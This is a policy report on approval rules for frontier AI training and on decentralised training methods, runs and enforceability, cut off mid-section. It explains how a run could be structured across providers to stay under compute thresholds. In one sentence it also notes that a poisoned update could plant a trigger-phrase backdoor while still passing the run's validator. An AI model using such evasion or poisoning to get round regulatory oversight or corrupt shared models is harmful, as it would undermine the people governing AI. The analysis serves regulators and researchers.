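# Approval rules for decentralised training of frontier AI models

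## What is an approval rule, and when is training decentralised?

Under an approval rule, an activity is unlawful until a regulator has reviewed required tests or documents and given permission. Since 2023, many people have argued that companies should need such permission to build or release frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI openly called for licences that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

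People proposing approval rules have mostly pictured one company training a model in one very large data centre. That was a fair description of the industry for years, but it fits less well now that big developers train single models across several data centres and startups have trained smaller ones on machines spread across several continents.

### A test and a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "FDA-style" regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it goes on to some further activity, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may carry out all or part of that activity. Carpenter and Ezell think the combination of the power to demand tests and the power to refuse permission is what matters. Many rules keep firms out of a market without requiring any experiments, and many others require experiments but leave the firm free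 to ignore the results.

Drug development shows how the two work together. A company first tests a new drug on animals. Before testing it on people in the United States, the company needs the FDA's Investigational New Drug status. Phase I trials then test for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company. The company compiles all of this, along with manufacturing data, into a very large dossier, which the FDA uses to decide whether the drug may be sold. After that decision, the FDA still inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, orders further trials, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

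Weaker rules would let the same company sell its drug without approval. Under registration, it would tell the agency who it is and what it makes, and could then start selling. Under a reporting rule, it would also hand over its trial results, but could start selling even if they were bad. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked this way, requiring developers of certain powerful models to send the government test results but not to get approval. Under an audit rule, an outside examiner would check whether the company had kept to its own safety plan or a published standard. A bad finding might embarrass the company or lead to a fine, but the drug would already be on sale. Under liability, the company would face legal action only after someone was hurt and sued.

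Conformity assessment is harder to classify. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show before deployment that it meets set standards, which partly resembles approval. Carpenter and Ezell still treat this as a different mechanism, which seems right, because meeting a standard is different from persuading an official who has read the trial data.

American drug law moved from one type of rule to the other. A 1906 act let the federal government inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove that the drug works in 1962.

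The veto changes how firms behave long before anyone uses it. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would want for itself, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would, and runs them the way the regulator prefers. Those tests, rather than the final decision, account for most of the system's cost. A company developing other drugs also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, though a group of strangers who came together for one project would have much less of one. The regulator's influence weakens once it has granted approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

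Applying this to AI is complicated because a model, unlike a molecule awaiting trials, does not exist until someone trains it. Permission to start training therefore cannot rest on tests of the model itself, only on plans, documents, or tests of earlier and smaller models. This stretches Carpenter and Ezell's definition somewhat, which is why the definition above includes "tests or documents". The nearest equivalent in drug regulation is permission to begin human trials, which the FDA gives when it has animal results but no human ones. Carpenter and Ezell do raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, because a thief can copy an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug does no harm on the shelf. They also list conditions that drug regulation depends on, such as the regulator's ability to see that a trial is taking place, and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

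### What goes into a model

A model is a very long list of numbers. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft US bill from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, describes it as the set of values, or weights, that define a mathematical function turning input data into output predictions. Training sets those weights. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next piece with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the guess would have been better. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers to hard problems (reinforcement learning). Anyone who holds all the final weights can run the model, given enough chips.

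One of the two inputs that matter here is compute, the processing that training uses. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Because compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, several lawmakers have written a compute threshold into law, meaning an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and counts the compute that the developer uses for later refinement. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations.

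A chip that managed 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the New York figure, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. The legal thresholds are total numbers of operations, although CSIS describes them as operations per second, which is what "FLOPS" with a capital S often means. A slow collection of machines can therefore reach them if it runs for long enough, which matters a good deal once the machines belong to volunteers.

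The other input is data, such as text, code, images and recordings. Developers have relied mainly on public material, but far more is in private hands, including conversations, readings from cars and security-camera footage, and its owners are often reluctant to give it to an AI company. They may not have to, because a data owner can train a copy of the model on its own machines and send back only the changes to the weights. One project described in *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) adds a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, to record who has had access to the data while the originals stay where they are. A party can therefore shape a model without owning any specialised chips. It can also damage the model, since training on noisy data can leave lasting faults.

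A contributor, then, is any party that supplies compute or data to a training run it does not control alone.

### Many places or many owners

Several machines can share the work of training a model by each training its own copy on a different portion of the data. At intervals, the machines exchange and combine the changes to their copies, which is called synchronisation. The traditional method synchronises after every small batch of data, which requires very fast connections inside one building. Newer low-communication methods reduce the frequency or size of these exchanges, in some cases by a factor of 500, which makes it feasible to use ordinary internet links.

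Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, criticise policy writers for lumping together two different uses of these methods. "Distributed" used to mean that a model trained on more than one chip, which is now true of every frontier model, so they propose reserving the word for training across distant sites under one central organisation. They call training "decentralised" when it relies on compute from a community of contributors and has no central coordinator. They then classify runs by how many parties contribute and how many sites hold the compute.

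| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

The right-hand column shows why the distinction matters. GPT-4.5 and INTELLECT-1 were both trained over long distances, but a regulator that wanted to stop GPT-4.5's training could have written to OpenAI. INTELLECT-1 was a much smaller model, with around 10 billion weights, and its copies synchronised over the internet about once every 38 minutes. Its chips belonged to several contributors, so a regulator might have contacted the wrong one.

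Kryś and colleagues put a question mark in the remaining square, where many parties have their compute in one place. Shared academic computing centres come close to this case. New York's RAISE Act exempts one such group by name, the Empire AI Consortium, whose member research institutions in the state share a computing centre. It is only a loose example because its members pool money more than chips.

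The grid sorts runs by the number of contributors, while the definition in words depends on the absence of a coordinator, and a run can have both many contributors and a coordinator. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors, for example, but one startup, Prime Intellect, organised it. Kryś and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they separate two kinds of centralisation. A run can depend on a single server that combines the copies, or on an organisation that decides what each chip does and monitors them all. A peer-to-peer network needs neither, because the participating machines deal directly with one another. By their account, nobody had built a fully decentralised training system as of 2025, although some startups had made it their stated goal. It seems better to treat decentralisation as a matter of degree, and to define it as training on compute from many independent parties with little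 or no central control. A regulator mainly needs to know whether a run has a coordinator, meaning a party that sets up the run, assigns the work and combines the results.

### Four runs

Four cases cover most of what an approval rule would have to deal with.

In the familiar kind of multi-site run, one large company trains a single model across, say, five data centres in different parts of a country, linked by fibre-optic cable. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. The main reason is electricity. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one. The company owns or rents all the chips, chooses the data and keeps the weights.

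In a consortium run, several identifiable organisations train a model together. For example, five universities, two cloud companies and a group of hospitals might collaborate across four countries. The universities and cloud companies supply chips, and the hospitals train copies of the model on patient records that stay on their own computers. A small foundation coordinates the run, and a contract sets out who may have the weights. Every member is known, but none supplies most of the compute or sees all the data. INTELLECT-1 is a real run of a similar kind, on a more modest scale.

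An open-network run has no contract or membership list. Anyone with suitable hardware can join without asking permission, contribute for a week and leave. Other machines check each newcomer's work using cryptographic proofs, and if some machines drop out, the network reorganises itself and continues. Contributors may be paid in a digital currency. The network Bittensor already pays participants in its own token, TAO, according to how much the models they train add to the whole. This shows that such a payment system can exist, but not that strangers could train a *frontier* model this way. An open-network run may have no central organisation that could apply for approval or be refused it.

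The last case is defined by its motive, which is to avoid the rules by splitting up a run. Suppose a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a place where the threshold is 10^26. It rents chips from four cloud providers, uses 3 × 10^25 operations at each, and occasionally synchronises the four copies over the internet. This is structuring, which means dividing one training run into parts that each fall below a legal threshold. New York's definition counts everything that went into the model, so the law still applies to the developer. But each provider sees a customer using less than a third of the limit and has no particular reason to contact the others. Structuring is technically hard to distinguish from an innocent run at several sites. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods have made it much more feasible, but say they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

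### The law at the end of 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before training a frontier model. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The US state laws that CSIS compares with it rely on published safety plans and risk assessments. New York comes closest to an approval rule in its wording. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no test results for an official to assess, so this is a registration requirement. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but not permission to train. At federal level, the executive order *Promoting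 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) expressly disclaims any mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, although *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the government has since been approving releases in practice. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), which Congress has not passed, would create an approval rule for development. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system with prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders. The CSIS comparison does not cover China, so these findings do not show whether approval rules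 exist worldwide.

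## How does training across many sites and owners work, and how large can it get?

The hard part of training one model across distant sites is sending data between them. Most of the progress since 2023 has come from reducing this traffic, either by synchronising less often or by sending less data each time.

### Agreeing after every batch

In ordinary data-parallel training, which synchronises after every batch, each machine computes a gradient from its own text. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and size of the next adjustment. The machines average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies of the model are identical when the next batch begins. The result is essentially the same as if one machine had processed all the text, so splitting the work doesn't reduce the model's quality.

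Sites that train a model together by exchanging gradients must send a lot of data, because a gradient is as long as the model. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each exchange would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take around 5,000 years. On the same connections, the largest model that could synchronise within ten minutes would have about 600 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

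The method also makes every machine wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can halt them all. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A network of volunteers would have far more interruptions, and nobody could go round replacing broken chips as Meta could with the hardware it controlled.

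### Letting the copies drift

The obvious way to reduce traffic between machines is to let their copies of the model differ for a while. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights after each batch), each machine trains alone for many batches, and then the machines average their weights. Exchanging weights every 100 batches, instead of gradients every batch, cuts traffic to a hundredth. This works fairly well because weights change slowly, whereas gradients vary a lot from one batch to the next. But the copies have trained on different data and their weights have changed in different ways, so a plain average tends to lose some of what each has learned.

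DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, improves on the plain average. Suppose that M machines start from the same shared weights, θ_old. Each trains alone for H batches, and machine m finishes with weights θ_m. The machines then compute:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

The first line averages the changes the machines have made to their copies of the model. The second line passes that average to another optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into adjustments), which treats it as a gradient. DiLoCo's optimiser has momentum, so it carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds. Simply subtracting Δ would give the plain average used in local SGD.

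Douillard's group went up to 500 batches between synchronisations with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality about as much as throwing away a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates from this that 10,000 machines would need roughly six times the compute of a centralised run to produce an equally good model. This is only a rough guess, because it is based on a result from eight machines. If it is roughly right, a compute threshold would overrate a model with thousands of contributors, because much of the compute would have gone into making up for drift between the machines.

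DiLoCo cuts total traffic, but after hundreds of batches without communication, every machine still sends everything at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, spreads out this traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronising them at different times. The machines keep training while a fragment is in transit, and applying it a few batches late makes little difference to the model's quality. According to Epoch AI, this method cuts the bandwidth a run needs about 100-fold when the machines also send 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

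Streaming DiLoCo proceeds at the pace of the slowest copy. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that constraint. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains on its own and sends fragments to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits for a minimum number of learners (one, in most of the experiments), then for a short grace period in case others are ready. It gives more weight to updates based on more data and sends the combined fragment back. If a learner drops out, the synchroniser carries on without it, and the learner catches up when it returns.

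The Google team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips, each failing on average once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion weights scored about the same on text benchmarks either way (69.8 and 69.7), and the two methods also matched at 9 billion weights. The failures were simulated on a far smaller number of real chips, so the quality results are stronger evidence than the reliability ones. The grace period mattered a lot when the team mixed two generations of chip. Waiting for all eight learners at every synchronisation gave an average score of 37.6 on image tasks but left some chips idle. Waiting for only one learner, with no grace period, kept the chips busy but gave a score of 25.7. Adding the grace period raised that to 37.0 and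 still kept the chips busy.

Google DeepMind (2026) has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can supply. A single firm still ran the training, and the synchroniser gives the run a clear centre. The synchroniser would be easy to overlook, though, because it runs on ordinary processors and needs much less computing power than any of the learners.

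### Sending less each time

Machines can also send less data in each exchange. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so each machine normally keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to its next update, a technique called error feedback.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights that a network of strangers trained over the internet, combines all of these with infrequent synchronisation (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At 32 bits per weight, a full update is 291 gigabytes (GB), which would take about six and a half hours to send over a 100 Mbps link. Each machine went through roughly 186,000 batches over the whole run, so sending a full update after every batch at that speed would have taken some 137 years.

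In the actual run, each contributor's machine trained for 30 batches, calculated how much its weights had changed, and split that update into chunks of 4,096 numbers. It kept only the 64 largest numbers in each chunk and sent each as a 2-bit value plus a 12-bit label for its position. A chunk therefore took up 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits before compression, a 146-fold reduction. This matches the compression the team reports, which shows that the team's figure is measured against 32-bit numbers. Against 16-bit numbers, which many training programs use, the reduction would be about 73-fold.

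| What the machine transfers | Size | Time at 100 Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| One full update, 32-bit | 291 GB | 6.5 hours |
| One full update, 16-bit | 145 GB | 3.2 hours |
| One compressed update | 2 GB | 2.7 minutes |
| Compressed updates from 19 other contributors | 38 GB | 50 minutes |

Every contributor to Covenant-72B had to download all the updates that counted in a round, up to 20 of them, and combine them itself. Contributors computed for only 20 minutes between synchronisations, so a contributor with a 100 Mbps connection would have spent most of the run waiting for downloads.

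Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, on links limited to 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. These figures are hard to reconcile if "Mb" means megabits, because sending 2 GB would take more than two minutes and receiving the rest about ten. The figures fit much better if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times as fast. In that case the contributors' connections were more like a data centre's than a household's, and the run is weaker evidence than it first appears that ordinary internet links are enough.

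A machine that uploads once every 30 batches, with each upload 146 times smaller than a full gradient, sends about 4,400 times less data than it would by uploading its full gradient after every batch. A run like this generates much less network traffic than regulators might expect, which also makes structuring more practical.

### Splitting the model

All of these methods require each participant to hold a whole copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, that meant a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. People with one gaming card can take part only if the network splits the model among participants.

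Pluralis Research, a startup, did this in its Agora system. It divided Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, into seven consecutive stages. Each machine, called a worker, holds the weights for one stage. A separate program called a trainer holds no weights and does not need a graphics chip. The trainer sends a passage of text to a worker on the first stage, carries the intermediate result (the "activations") to a worker on the second, and so on until the last stage calculates the error. It then goes back through the same workers in reverse order, and each calculates the gradient for its own weights. Several workers hold copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they average a rotating 5% of their weights to stop the copies from drifting too far apart.

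Without compression, the traffic between stages would overload a home connection. A passage of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) produces about 671 megabits of activations at every boundary between stages, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps, and the same amount of data has to come back. Pluralis designed its model so that the signal between stages always fits into about 100 times fewer numbers. Developers have to build this constraint into the model from the start. The model has 8.6 billion weights, while a conventional model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

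It is unclear how much quality the run lost by being decentralised. Avraham and colleagues found that a centralised model's error was only slightly lower, but they gave that model the same compressed design and the same partial averaging. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of slow and unreliable machines, but not the effect of compression. They report that the design did no harm in separate tests on smaller models. The network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips of a few years ago.

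Larger models should make this kind of splitting easier. Doubling the width of the model doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within them, so each machine does more work per byte it receives. Avraham and colleagues call this a reason for optimism, and the basic reasoning is sound, although their evidence comes from models with 1 billion and 8.6 billion weights. Adding more stages to fit a bigger model onto small cards would lengthen the trainer's route through them and lose some of the gain.

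Splitting the model also changes who ends up with it. Every contributor to Covenant-72B had the full weights on its own machine, whereas a contributor to Pluralis-8B had one of seven stages. Pluralis itself seems to have held the full weights, since it ran machines on all seven stages and saved copies of the stages to cloud storage, although Avraham and colleagues state that no single party ever holds them.

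### Letting strangers in

An open network cannot assume that contributors' chips do the work assigned to them, as a company training on its own chips can. A contributor might send useless updates, copy someone else's, or collect the reward without doing any work.

The Covenant-72B training run used a system called Gauntlet, which runs on the Bittensor blockchain, and anyone with the hardware could join. The system assigned each contributor some of the training data, and at the end of each round the contributor uploaded a compressed update to online storage. A program called a validator then sampled the updates, measured the model's error on a small amount of text with and without each one, and scored contributors by how much their updates reduced the error.

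The validator also tested whether each update helped more on the contributor's assigned data than on random data, as it should if the contributor had trained on the assigned data. If the update helped more on the random data, the contributor received a negative score, which made copying from others risky. The validator picked the best updates, at most 20 a round, and each contributor's machine rescaled these updates before averaging them so that no contributor could dominate. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted an update each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The scores also determined the rewards, and a few spare contributors were always ready to replace anyone who left.

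This is a reasonable way to find out whether an update is useful, but it may not catch a harmful one. An update that improved the model on ordinary web text but also trained it to misbehave in response to a rare phrase could presumably still score well.

Pluralis relied on controlling who could join. A single server, the Authorizer, checked whether each machine had enough memory, a fast enough connection and an unmodified copy of the software running. It assigned each machine that passed to a stage and issued it a signed credential that the other machines could verify directly. The credential expired after a short time, so Pluralis could expel someone by not renewing it. The company capped the run at about 60 outside contributors at once. Over the run, requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of those addresses were admitted, most after hours of waiting.

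Both projects called themselves permissionless, but in each of them a known organisation still did important jobs.

| Task | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the model and choosing the data | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admitting contributors | Open to anyone who registered on the blockchain | Pluralis's Authorizer |
| Choosing which updates count | Validator | No scoring; faulty machines shut themselves down |
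| Combining the updates | Every contributor's machine | Pluralis's machines |
| Adjusting the run midway | Covenant AI | Pluralis |

The last task involves important decisions during the run. When Covenant-72B drew fewer participants than expected, the team changed the schedule for the size of the weight adjustments, and it changed a second setting to restart progress when training stalled late in the run. Pluralis kept adding machines where a stage fell behind, and it supplied all the computing power for the first and last stages, which made up about 30% of the total by the chips' advertised speeds. Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis could have stopped it at any time by switching off its own machines, since no contributor held the first or last stage.

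Stopping Covenant-72B would have been harder, because its contributors combined the updates themselves and held complete copies of the model. But somebody may still have had more control than the design suggests. After the run, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused one of the network's co-founders, Jacob Steeves, of running a "decentralisation theatre", and said that the network had suspended payments to Covenant's projects and taken away its moderation rights. *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* ("Serious allegations against Bittensor"), an article in the German trade publication BTC-ECHO, noted that nobody had independently confirmed the charges. If the charges are true, one person could put heavy pressure on a supposedly leaderless project by cutting off its money.

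### The record so far

The table lists the main runs that pre-trained a model from scratch on machines belonging to several owners. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on a standard rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who took part | MMLU score |
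|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved members, with up to 112 H100 chips | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3 × 10^23 | Approved members | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 chips; at least 70 contributors | 67.1% |
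| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone the Authorizer admitted; 330 machines | – |

The early results were poor. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on MMLU than Llama-2-7B, a smaller model that Meta trained conventionally, which scored 41.7%. Consilience did no better than random guessing among four options. These scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who had a rival model to promote but tested all the models under the same conditions. Epoch AI reached a similar view of INTELLECT-1 using a different method, placing it level with a conventional model of 1.5 billion weights trained with about the same amount of compute.

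Covenant-72B is much better. It slightly outscored Llama-2-70B on MMLU (67.1% to 65.6%) after training on little more than half as many tokens, though it did worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B roughly matches a good open model from about three years earlier. Its lead on MMLU came from the last 1% or so of training, when the team switched to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, and its score rose from 62.5%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. I would put more weight on the broad similarity than on any single score.

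Pluralis-8B, which finished on 23 June 2026, is the newest of these runs and used about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. It is the better evidence about consumer hardware, since 55% of its contributors' machines had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090). Training continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When a large group of contributors left at once, the model's error recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

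0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant's claim to the record. It announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile, and had begun retraining the model in public. Epoch AI did not list this model among the largest decentralised runs in its December 2025 review. The number of weights does not show how long a model was trained, so this run is hard to compare with Covenant-72B's, which used 1.1 trillion tokens.

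### Reinforcement learning

Everything in the table is pre-training. Reinforcement learning suits a scattered network better, because most of the machine time goes into generating attempts at problems, which a program then scores. A machine generating attempts needs a recent copy of the model's weights, but it sends back only text and doesn't exchange gradients with other machines. The copy can be two to five versions out of date, so the machine can keep working while the next version downloads.

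Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. It started from an existing open model, QwQ-32B, and collected attempts from more than 800 machines. The machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights is 64 GB, which takes nearly an hour and a half to download on a 100 Mbps link. The machines writing attempts don't have to upload anything of that size.

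INTELLECT-2's performance was less impressive than the logistics of training it. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether this was due to decentralisation or a more general problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks that run's success prepares the way for bigger decentralised ones. But it could just as well be a bad sign for decentralised training, since a company founded to train models over the internet went back to conventional hardware when it wanted a better model.

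Reinforcement learning still matters for an approval rule because a group can skip pre-training. It can download a capable model that someone else has released and improve it over a network much too slow to train one from scratch.

### How much larger could the runs get?

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. It would need about 20 times more compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 200 times more to reach New York's 10^26. The gap is probably wider for the best models of late 2026, because Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year.

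Decentralised runs had been growing faster, by about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. This estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year instead, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take about ten years. Rapid growth was also easier at first because the trend began from almost nothing. Another 20-fold increase during 2026 would have produced a run of around 10^25 operations, but Covenant-72B, the largest 2026 run with a known amount of compute, is more than 20 times smaller.

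Bandwidth does not look like the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the methods above, synchronising every 100 batches and sending 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections, and that sending fragments during training would double that size again. Under the usual scaling rules, training data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model 16 times larger would need about 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which would exceed the EU's threshold. Nobody has combined all these methods at such a scale, and Epoch AI expects some of them to fail.

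Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI used two earlier networks to gauge how many people might contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, 100 days of training would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to the training runs of frontier models in 2023 and 2024. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would buy a site capable of a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, and that the current pace of growth could last another three to six years.

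Both comparisons are generous to decentralised training. Folding@home's volunteers ran a very different kind of calculation, as Kryś and colleagues point out, so the same machines would be slower at training a model. Its peak was also less than three times the speed of Covenant AI's network in late 2025, so the low end of the range leaves less room for growth than "30-fold" suggests. Bitcoin's miners invested $30 billion because the network paid them in something they could sell. A training network would need to offer a comparable return, and none of the runs above has shown that people will pay that much for the resulting model. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs will not catch up this decade, though they may not trail very far behind.

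The largest AI companies have little reason to train over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. They still have a reason to spread a run over several of their own data centres, because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI has examined how one company could split a 10-gigawatt training run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt each, connected by a dedicated fibre network. For the next few years, a frontier model trained at many sites will therefore most likely have a single owner, while models with many owners will probably be smaller and some way behind the frontier.

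## Which features of compute and data decide whether a rule can be enforced?

Approval works for drugs partly because of what drugs and drug companies are like. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make it possible, and frontier AI met several of them poorly even when every large model was trained in one building. Spreading the chips and data over many owners makes some of these conditions much harder to meet but does not affect others.

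### What drug approval depends on

A regulator needs a product it can identify. For drugs this is the molecule, more than the company, and the law helps by defining categories such as Investigational New Drug. The regulator also needs to know which firms are doing the work. Drug developers rarely stay anonymous, because development is expensive and a company that wants a patent has to claim the molecule openly. Tests must also be able to measure the risks. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for instance, so they know what to look for and how likely it is.

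The remaining conditions concern what the regulator can see. It can tell that a company is testing a drug because trials involve hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians as well as the FDA. It can usually tell that a company is developing or selling one too, and insurance is much of the reason, since patients who want their insurer to pay need a recognised provider and a listed drug. The system has gaps, such as people who grow cannabis to treat themselves. The industry is also small enough to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval rules depend partly on having an oligopoly, a market with a few large firms, though they admit nobody has proved it.

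Training on many owners' machines mainly makes it harder for a regulator to know who is involved. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell wrote that the originators of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers build on) were generally well known. They also point out that regulated firms tend to develop compliance departments, which keep records of the firm's activities that officials can read. A hundred strangers with graphics cards have no such department, and they make the industry harder to monitor. Monitoring is expensive even when the firms are few and well documented. American government agencies, for example, employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

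Runs that anyone can join are in some ways the easiest to see, because a project that wants strangers to take part has to advertise. Covenant-72B's contributors registered on a public blockchain, so a regulator could easily have learned that the run existed, but might not have learned who was taking part. A run split up to avoid the rules is much harder to spot, since only the developer knows that the parts belong together.

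Decentralised training still produces a single model, however many machines take part, because synchronisation repeatedly combines their copies into one set of weights. Later modifications blur what counts as a new model, as Carpenter and Ezell say, but this is just as true of a model trained in a single data centre.

Spreading out compute and data also does not change the testing problem. One of Carpenter and Ezell's two main doubts about approval for AI is that nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, or samples nearly as large as those drug regulators rely on. Better tracking of chips would not help with that. Decentralisation does change who could do the testing, since someone has to hold the complete weights and be willing to pay for the work.

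### Compute in small pieces

Compute has usually looked easier to regulate than the other inputs to a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large amounts are easy to detect, owners can exclude other people from using it, anyone can measure it, and a handful of companies make nearly all the chips. The paper rates compute "high" on all four counts and data "high" on none. But its argument mostly assumes tens of thousands of data-centre chips in one place, and some of the reasons hold up better than others when the chips are scattered.

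Decentralisation weakens detection most. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts. Such a facility needs permits, heavy cooling and a large grid connection, and it is usually easy to find in satellite images. A single server with eight of the same chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight average American homes. If chips run at 30% of their advertised speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, a run that reached New York's threshold of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about 4,900 of these servers, using some 50 megawatts in total. If each server were at a different address, none would give an electricity company much reason to investigate. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that decentralised training might undermine detection. They also note that finding a data centre doesn't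 reveal what it is computing.

A single graphics card is as excludable as a data centre, because whoever has the chip can unplug it. But decentralised training changes who that is. When a developer rents chips, the regulator can write to the cloud company, and one letter may stop thousands of them. In an open network, only contributors can unplug their machines, and they want the run to go ahead. The regulator would have to find and persuade them one at a time.

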